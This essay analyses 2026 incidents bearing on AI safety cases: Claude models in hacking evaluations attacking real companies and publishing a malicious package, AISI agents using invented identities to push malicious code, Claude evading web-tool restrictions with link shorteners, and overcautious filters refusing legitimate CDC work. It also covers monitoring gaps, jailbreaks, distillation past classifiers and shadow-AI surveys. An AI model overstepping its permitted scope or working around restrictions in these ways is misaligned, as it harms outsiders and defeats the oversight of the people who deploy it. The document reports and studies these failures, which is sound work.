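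The tests were hacking exercises, built by the evaluation firm Irregular, in which Claude had to break into an imaginary company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the imaginary one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

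Anthropic had transcripts of these incidents, but nobody noticed the earliest, from April, until 24 July. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

The first search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, and disclosed it in September. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four.

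Anthropic took about seven months to find the oldest incident, and started looking only because of another company's announcement. Before the fourth incident became public, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three. Mowshowitz similarly asks whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model inside the company. The question is fair, although he goes too far in treating all 141,006 runs as having had open access, since Anthropic said only that access was possible.

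Anthropic explained on 31 August that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the effort missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

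The blog post, presumably referring to these evaluations, says that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. How much this rate misses depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or individual exchanges. If it samples whole runs, the chance of picking any of the seven runs involved in the four incidents is 1 − 0.998⁷, or 1.4 per cent. If it samples individual exchanges, a run with 500 exchanges has a 63 per cent chance of contributing at least one. But an isolated exchange from a hacking exercise shows a model hacking, as the exercise asked it to. Detecting the problem would also have required knowing which systems were in bounds, which the instructions didn't specify.

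The misconfiguration may have affected more than one client. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that OpenAI described a similar incident in August, in which models under test could reach the public internet. It quotes Irregular as saying it has fixed the problems. When developers use the same evaluator, a single mistake by that evaluator may leave several of them trusting unreliable tests at the same time.

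Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 counted on staff at other AI developers to notice suspicious behaviour. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the July incident that an internal team saw unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May. The significance of this was not escalated within the company, and the team's observation made no difference for almost two months.

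### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did better at monitoring and worse at containment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one hacking exercise, which the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

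Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, which acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

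The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Three days is a long time for an agent to be loose on the internet, but it is much shorter than seven months. The alert came from general network monitoring, which AISI could do because it owned the machines. Anthropic could not see the network traffic, and it had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when it published its August Risk Report more than two weeks later.

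AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Careful deployers may be especially prone to this error because they remember considering the question and may not notice that the answer has changed.

### Real websites and missing filters

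In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, with less dramatic results. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to the US government and that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of the actions happened during internal use, so it is harder to attribute them all to test conditions.

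A different failure involved Anthropic's own filters against help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when the company first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations between the models and contractors whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes these figures from Anthropic's August Risk Report, and the blog post on the report gives matching ones.

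The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs could not show that detection had been lost. Anthropic had also relied on the vendors to vet the contractors, and later acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors assigned to test the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

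Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building such a weapon would take weeks of sustained help. This conclusion is reasonable, although it relies on one model's reading of a huge archive. But the length of the gap is worrying. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February, while the filters were off, and did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in that period from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

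The deletion test does not remove developer-run controls, but a developer that can measure its controls may not have done so. In one part of Anthropic's business, filter coverage was zero for eleven months. A safety case that took full credit for the filters would have been wrong there, however careful the contractors' employers were. The developer needs to check that its controls are running on every route to the model, including routes it does not think of as deployment.

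An outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms in April. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use without its biological filters for about two weeks. As with AISI, the response was quick once the problem was known, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of confirming the tip.

### If the experts failed

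These incidents raise two separate questions: how often agents misbehave, and whether anyone notices when they do. It is partly right to infer that an insurer has no chance of keeping track of its agents if Anthropic, OpenAI and a government institute can't, but that inference combines the two questions.

The incidents are a poor guide to how often an insurer's agent would misbehave. The evaluators had reduced the usual safeguards and told the models to break into computers. Such exercises reward persistence, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It tested its released safeguards against the three incidents it reported in July and found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three, while Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

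Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about safeguards while the company withheld its logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, so there may soon be an independent check of the claim.

This could also affect ordinary customers, because Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its filters, and the contractors' case shows that filters can be missing without anyone noticing. In simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how far such results carry over to the real world.

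Some of the conditions that provoked this behavior in the models also occur in offices. Both Anthropic and AISI found that agents were more likely to overstep their limits when a task was or seemed impossible. An insurer's agent will get many such tasks, such as having to settle a claim by Friday when the garage has not sent an invoice. Fabricating an invoice is very different from attacking a software project, but it would be the same habit of finishing the job by any available means.

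The incidents are better evidence about whether people notice problems. The lack of filters may explain why the models attacked real companies, but not why nobody read the transcripts. If anything, evaluators who have switched off one safeguard have more reason to watch the others. Their mistakes were also not specific to AI research, and the insurer could easily make the same ones. Two companies misunderstood each other about a network connection, and a warning did not reach the people who could act on it.

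In some respects, though, an ordinary company is better placed. Irregular and Anthropic thought their environment was sealed, whereas the insurer knows that its agent is handling real money. Customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses will also soon complain, which alerts the insurer to those errors, though few customers will report being overpaid.

The public knows about these failures because the organisations looked for them and published what they found. An ordinary deployer that has reported no incident may have had none, or may never have looked. AISI's and Anthropic's agents each encountered both attentive and inattentive strangers. The maintainer of the software project saw through the fake identities. The public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but by then the package had given the model a way into a security company's systems.

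An organisation with expertise and good intentions may still fail to monitor its agents, so a developer can't assume that sophisticated customers will notice problems. The developer has to find out whether customers keep logs, who reads them and how soon, and whether that person can stop the agent.

### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic has turned the lessons into a set of practices, and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Partners running cyber evaluations on their own systems should:

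- run the model in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the model's own interface, and verify this before every evaluation;
- check the sandbox for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved;
- state in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed, as orders to the model and not as descriptions of its surroundings;
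- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, with a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise, alerts a human and ends the run when the model exceeds them.

If an evaluation does need internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself, and it resumed outside cyber evaluations once those practices were in place. It has also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. These checks matter because a safety case that relies on a partner's unverified commitment still assumes a careful deployer.

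The practices do not apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic excludes these customers because released models come with real-time filters and because cyber evaluations are unusually provocative. It is preparing companion practices for organisations that have Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. The exclusion is sensible for attacks on outsiders, since an insurer does not need to cut its agent off from the internet to settle a routine claim.

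But the practices cover much more than the prohibited cyber activity that the filters address. Stating what the agent may touch, ensuring that its tasks are possible, and giving the monitor the rules would help against an agent that pays the wrong claims. The first item on the list would have made the rest less urgent for the evaluators. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred, with or without monitoring, if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

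## Access limits in practice

Cutting a test environment off from the internet protects outsiders even if nobody reads the transcripts. Once in place, access limits depend much less on anyone's attention than review and monitoring do. But the term "access limits" covers limits both on who may use a model and on what the model may access, and a safety case needs to distinguish the two.

### Two kinds of limit

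The developer normally decides who may use a model. It can vet customers, reject some, and run filters that withhold certain abilities from anyone it hasn't approved. These limits support claims about misuse, because a criminal who can't get the model can't use it to write malware. They do little to prevent accidents, since an approved customer's agent can make the same mistakes as anyone else's.

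The deployer normally decides what the model can access, including files, credentials, networks and payments. Suppose the insurer's payment system caps the claims agent's payouts at $20,000 a day. Wrong payments can then cost the insurer at most $20,000 a day, whether the agent is confused, hijacked or scheming. The insurer has something close to an inability argument for that one kind of harm, as long as the agent can't bypass the cap.

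A developer can't count such a cap in its safety case unless it knows that customers set one. Suppose its agents cause 100 incidents a year, each costing $1 million without limits and $10,000 with them. If every customer sets the limits, the incidents cost $1 million a year. If the limits are missing in a fifth of the incidents, the total is $20.8 million, of which $20 million comes from customers without limits.

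### One model, two releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers that screen for requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry, the development of rival frontier models, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. API customers get a refusal unless they opt in to the fallback.

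Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations that defend important software access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned similar access for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber ones still in place.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters overcautious, and in early data they fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests) in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If the insurer builds its agent on Fable 5 and opts in to the fallback, Opus 4.8 may handle a claim about a chemical spill, so any safety argument about the agent has to hold for both models.

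Anthropic's terms forbade using its models to develop rival models, but its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 rated this ban as a weak mitigation. Anthropic now enforces the ban with classifiers, and argues that this avoids helping the developers who are most willing to break it. The safety argument then depends on how well the classifiers work, which Anthropic can test, instead of on customers obeying the terms.

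Choosing the right customers matters more with Mythos 5, because Anthropic thinks the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also thinks a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Vetting customers also doesn't change how the model behaves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and that its internal workings suggest it recognises these actions as transgressions. Fable 5 has the same weights, so it presumably does this too.

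Anthropic has widened access in stages. By early June more than 200 companies and governments could use the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes. The security programme has three tiers. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their own security controls.

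Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how other customers can get the results of the model's work without direct access to it. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of weaknesses with suggested patches, but it cannot ask the model for an attack. This approach relies much less on the customer's honesty than vetting does, but it relies on the security firms that build such products to keep the model to its task.

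### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. OpenAI illustrates the difference with requests about a published software flaw:

| Level | Who gets it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses to write a working exploit and offers safer help |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Writes the exploit for testing, but won't run it against a live target |
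| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger verification | Runs it against a live target |

OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The safety of the top access level therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits and what those users are authorised to attack.

From June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. OpenAI has since renamed the scheme Daybreak. Even a limit on who may use a model therefore depends partly on the deployer. OpenAI vets the company, but the company's administrators enable access for particular employees or projects, and the company decides whether a former employee's login still works.

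### How the limits on users have held

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them was a contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

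This is probably the same episode as the contractor access to Mythos Preview that Anthropic later confirmed in its August Risk Report, since the dates and route match. If so, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and careful vetting of customers would not have helped.

Restricted access also becomes harder to protect as more organisations receive it. If 200 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year.

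A safety case that depends on admitting only certain users requires the developer to be able to identify them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, such as Cisco, kept access to the preview version, while the EU's cyber security agency lost it.

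The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

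### Extraction despite the terms of service

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of breaking American developers' terms of use. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024, these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (small pieces of text) for training their own models.

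The companies sent some requests through proxies called "transfer stations", which bypassed geographic restrictions and made the requests hard to trace. They sent others through cloud providers, or through aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Spreading the work across these routes made it harder for any single provider to notice it.

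The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 went on sale in June with a classifier against distillation, then was unavailable for more than two weeks. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got what it needed within about three months despite the classifier. The classifier may still have reduced what Moonshot could take, since Anthropic designed it to pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8.

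The advisory gets at least one detail wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. American agencies also aren't neutral about Chinese competition. Even so, the general finding is easy to believe, because terms of service have little force against a company that can hide its identity.

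Distillation can undermine a safety case that relies on access limits, because it can pass a model's abilities to people who never had access to the model. Anthropic has warned that distillers could release near-frontier abilities without suitable safeguards. If they also publish the weights, no one can limit access to the distilled model.

The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could also harm ordinary deployers. If a developer wrongly suspected the insurer, the claims agent would work from worse answers and nobody at the insurer would know. A visible fallback to a weaker model is safer for wrongly suspected customers.

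### What deployers let agents touch

There seems to be no good published measurement that would tell a developer what companies let their agents reach, such as how many agents have a login for the payroll system. Surveys tend to ask managers how worried they are. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, cites a survey by the software company Nutanix in which 87 per cent of executives said that shadow AI creates business risk. Ward also warns that agents can query databases and modify live records without human oversight.

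The most useful figures are for Claude Code, where nearly half of command-line users had rules allowing almost any command. These rules determine when the agent has to ask permission, while its access depends on the user's account. But an agent that may run any Python program without asking can do almost anything the account can do. Unless someone sets up a separate account for the agent, it has whatever access the employee has built up over the years.

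Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much damage a missing limit can allow. In one, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. Credentials that covered only its own jobs would have protected everyone else's. In the other, Claude broke into real organisations during Irregular's hacking exercises, and a closed network connection would have stopped it. Neither limit would have required anyone to predict what the model would do.

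Both incidents involved an AI developer's own work, so they aren't evidence of how common such damage is elsewhere. Anthropic has a policy of publishing reports about its models' behaviour, but an insurer whose agent deleted a folder of claims would probably restore the backup without disclosing the incident.

Agents can also get around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to evade restrictions in its web-fetching tool and, in other cases, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The effects were minimal, but the workarounds show why it matters where a deployer puts a limit. If the claims agent is merely instructed to pay out no more than $20,000 a day, it has to enforce the limit on itself. If the payment system enforces the limit, the agent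 would have to defeat a separate system, which the insurer can test in advance.

A developer can make narrow permissions the default and broad ones tedious to grant, but it usually can't see when a customer's administrator, tired of requests for access, gives the agent the same rights as a senior employee.

### The Pentagon's refusal

Some deployers openly reject the developer's limits. The US Department of Defense told Anthropic that it would decide for itself how to use Claude, within the law.

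American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. By January 2026, the terms for military use permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

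Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The warfare argument is an ordinary safety argument about a product's limits, while the surveillance argument is partly about safety and partly a political objection to a use that may well be legal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

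Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. In January he had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on the grounds that it creates operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument is serious because a commander can't easily plan around a tool if its maker might later dispute whether a task counts as surveillance. Voters, who can remove a government, also have no say over a supplier.

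According to the court, however, Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic therefore could not interrupt an operation or know whether the Pentagon was keeping to the agreement. If Anthropic had kept some technical power to enforce its limits, the government would have had better grounds to fear interference.

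Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two different statutes.

The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that one designation was arbitrary. It added that the department remained free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems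 a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October The Next Web reported that the company had asked for a rehearing (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

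### What a developer can claim about an unwilling deployer

The judges were deciding what a government may do to a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. A safety case would have to address that second question without relying on the contract. Before the dispute, Anthropic could at least cite the Pentagon's agreement as evidence that the Pentagon would respect the two limits. Afterwards, Anthropic had direct evidence that the Pentagon would not accept them, so it could no longer count them as safeguards in a safety case.

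If Anthropic had supplied the model on the Pentagon's terms, it could not have argued that the model was safe for any lawful use without contradicting its own account of Claude's reliability. A use can be lawful even if the model picks the wrong target too often to be safe.

It could instead have relied on the military's own controls. Armed forces test weapons, write rules of engagement and employ lawyers, and they may do some of this more rigorously than an AI company would. This could support a conditional claim that Claude is safe enough wherever those controls meet a stated standard. The Pentagon would have to show that they do, because Anthropic can't see how it uses Claude and it is unlikely to publish the evidence.

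Training the model to refuse the two uses would not require any view of the customer's systems. But a request to compare two photographs may not reveal that the answer will guide a missile. Refusals also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a remedy. The Pentagon would probably regard a trained refusal as the veto it had rejected.

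The remaining choice is to exclude the uses from the safety case and refuse to supply the model for them, which is roughly what Anthropic did. This keeps the claim about Claude accurate, but it may not protect people from an unreliable weapon if the Pentagon buys a different model for the same job, which could be less reliable than Claude.

The dispute also weakens an argument in Anthropic's February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which counted governments' caution about AI as a moderate mitigation. A month earlier, Hegseth had told the largest department in the US government to demand unrestricted lawful use in every AI contract, and in February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's executives. Demanding permission does not prove that the department relied heavily on AI, but it is hard to describe the department as cautious.

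## Unsanctioned and uncontrolled use

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's limits openly, so the two sides could argue about them. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account usually tells neither the employer nor the developer what the letter is for. Such use is unsanctioned, meaning that the responsible organisation has not approved it. In workplaces it is called shadow AI, and people often conflate it with uncontrolled use.

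### Four things that are easy to confuse

Use is unapproved if the responsible organisation has not agreed to it, and forbidden if someone with authority has ruled it out. It is unmonitored if nobody examines a record of it, and uncontrollable if only the person running the model could restrict or stop it. Each of the following invented cases has just one of these features.

| Case | Unapproved | Forbidden | Unmonitored | Uncontrollable |
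|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer has no AI policy. An adjuster uses a public chatbot on the office network, where the security team logs the traffic and could block it. | Yes | No | No | No |
| A software firm has its engineers train a rival model on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's terms ban. The firm's managers follow the work closely. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The insurer approves its claims agent and could switch it off at any time, but nobody reads the logs. | No | No | Yes | No |
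| A university approves a researcher's project with an open-weight model on her own computer. She sends in full logs every week, but nobody else could stop the machine. | No | No | No | Yes |

The second case is possible because an employer can approve a use that the developer forbids. Forbidden use can also be closely monitored. According to the blog jcmunera.pages.dev, Anthropic took action against 793 malicious users of Claude for breaking its usage policy between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had to be monitoring these users to do this.

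Unsanctioned use and uncontrolled use affect a safety case differently. An employer cannot assign a reviewer to an agent it doesn't know about, so unsanctioned use usually lacks human review and monitoring by the deployer. But when an employee logs in to Claude or ChatGPT with a personal account, the developer's filters still run and the developer usually keeps the conversation. It may not keep conversations for an approved customer with a zero-retention contract, so it can know more about some unsanctioned use than about approved use.

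### What the workplace surveys asked

1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) reports a survey of 5,200 desk-based workers in six countries, 27 per cent of whom had used AI applications their employer had not bought or approved. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* gives a figure of 71 per cent for the UK. Geography explains little of the gap, since 1Password's UK figure was 28 per cent, and chance would account for only a few points in random samples of this size.

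Other surveys of employees fall in between, including Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*, one by BlackFog (2026), one by Cybernews (reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*), and one for PagerDuty (reported in Janke's *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, 2026). Two more surveys asked British managers about their staff, one by the automation company Turbotic (reported in Decision Marketing's *Shadow AI ‘out of control’ in marketing departments*) and one by the design studio Studio Graphene (reported in Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses*, 2026).

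| Sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers, six countries | Having used AI apps the employer had not bought or approved | 27% | Access management |
| Lenovo | 6,000 staff of firms with 1,000 or more employees, 12 countries | Using AI outside IT's oversight | 20–33% | Managed devices and security |
| BlackFog | 2,000 staff of firms with over 500 employees, UK and US | Using AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% | Protection against data theft |
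| Cybernews | Over 1,000 employees, US | Using AI tools the employer had not formally approved | 59% | Security news |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, large firms, four countries | Having used AI while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% | Software for running IT operations |
| Microsoft | 2,003 employees, UK | Having ever used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% | Workplace AI |
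| Studio Graphene | 500 business leaders, UK | Knowing or suspecting that staff use unapproved AI | 48% | Design and software |
| Turbotic | Over 1,000 senior decision-makers, UK | Suspecting unapproved use | 88% | Automation |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the difference comes from the period the question covers. Microsoft's 71 per cent includes anyone who had ever used an unapproved tool, and the figure falls to 51 per cent for people who did so every week. The first figure includes workers who tried a chatbot once in 2023, and a safety engineer can learn very little from such cases.

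The surveys also differ on whether they ask about approval or prohibition. In the Cybernews survey, 59 per cent used tools their company had not formally approved, but only 10 per cent of employees said such use was strictly prohibited, while 23 per cent said their company had no official policy on it and 16 per cent said the company actively encouraged it. Many of these people were not breaking any rule. Of those who had put possibly sensitive information into unapproved tools, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew they used such tools and supported it.

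PagerDuty's figure is higher than BlackFog's or Cybernews's, which is puzzling because PagerDuty asked about use that workers believed policy did not permit, and that ought to be rarer than use nobody had approved. The sample may explain some of this, since respondents worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and 86 per cent of them believed their employer had formal AI policies. Some workers may also assume that any tool missing from an approved list is not permitted. It is also unclear what the 66 per cent is a percentage of, because Janke gives it first as a share of all office professionals and later as a share of those who have used AI.

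Many employees don't know the rules well enough to say whether they have broken them. In 1Password's survey, 11 per cent of employees outside IT and security did not know their company's AI policy, and 16 per cent thought there was no policy. Among IT and security staff, the figures were 1 per cent and 6 per cent. If a company explained its rules better, reported unsanctioned use might rise or fall even if nobody changed how they worked.

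In a TrustedTech survey reported by TechCentral.ie, 48 per cent of respondents admitted using unapproved tools. The rate was 65 per cent among senior decision-makers, more than double that among employees below that level. If everyone in the survey belonged to one of these two groups, senior decision-makers must have made up nearly half the sample. In a workforce where they made up a tenth of the staff, the same rates would give an overall figure of no more than about 36 per cent.

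Employers also rely on these people to enforce their controls. BlackFog found that 69 per cent of respondents at president or C-level thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 81 per cent of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. A developer that assumes a careful deployer often pictures careful managers and careless staff, but these answers suggest the reverse may be true.

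Turbotic's 88 per cent is not comparable with the figures from employees, because one worker's behaviour can be enough to make a manager suspect unapproved use. If only 2 per cent of workers used unapproved AI, and they were spread at random among firms with 100 staff, about 87 per cent of those firms would have at least one such worker. A survey of their managers would then produce almost the same result as Turbotic's if they all guessed correctly. Studio Graphene asked a similar group a similar question and got 48 per cent. Turbotic's figure may be higher because it chose people involved in AI projects, who would have more reason to wonder what their colleagues were doing.

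### Sponsors and their remedies

Most of these companies sell something that would help with the problem they describe. Lenovo's release moves from its survey to its managed security service within a page. The survey found that more than 70 per cent of employees use AI every week and that up to a third work beyond IT oversight. The release's headline does not match these findings, and appears to apply the 70 per cent figure to employees working beyond IT oversight.

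Even the lower figure may not be a direct measurement. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives it as a range, from a fifth to a third of workers. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, 22 per cent of AI users in the survey said their employer provided no AI tools, and 31 per cent said it provided no training. Those numbers are close to the ends of the range, which may come from them. If so, Lenovo inferred that people were outside IT's oversight from their lack of employer-provided tools or training.

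A commercial interest doesn't make a survey wrong, however, and it cannot explain why the results differ. 1Password has as much to gain from alarming answers as BlackFog does, yet it reported one of the lowest figures. Sponsors have more influence over which question they ask and which answer they put in the headline.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. TechInformed reports that 58 per cent of employees intentionally used AI at work, and that nearly half admitted using it in ways that breached company policy. In the Australian results, the University of Melbourne and KPMG put the share who had contravened policies and guidelines at 44 per cent. If "nearly half" refers to the employees who used AI, as seems likely, it amounts to a little over a quarter of all employees.

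That is close to 1Password's figure, but the researchers asked a different question. Someone can breach policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it data the employer wanted kept out. The study is nearly two years old, which is a long time in the use of AI. KPMG also sells advice on the subject.

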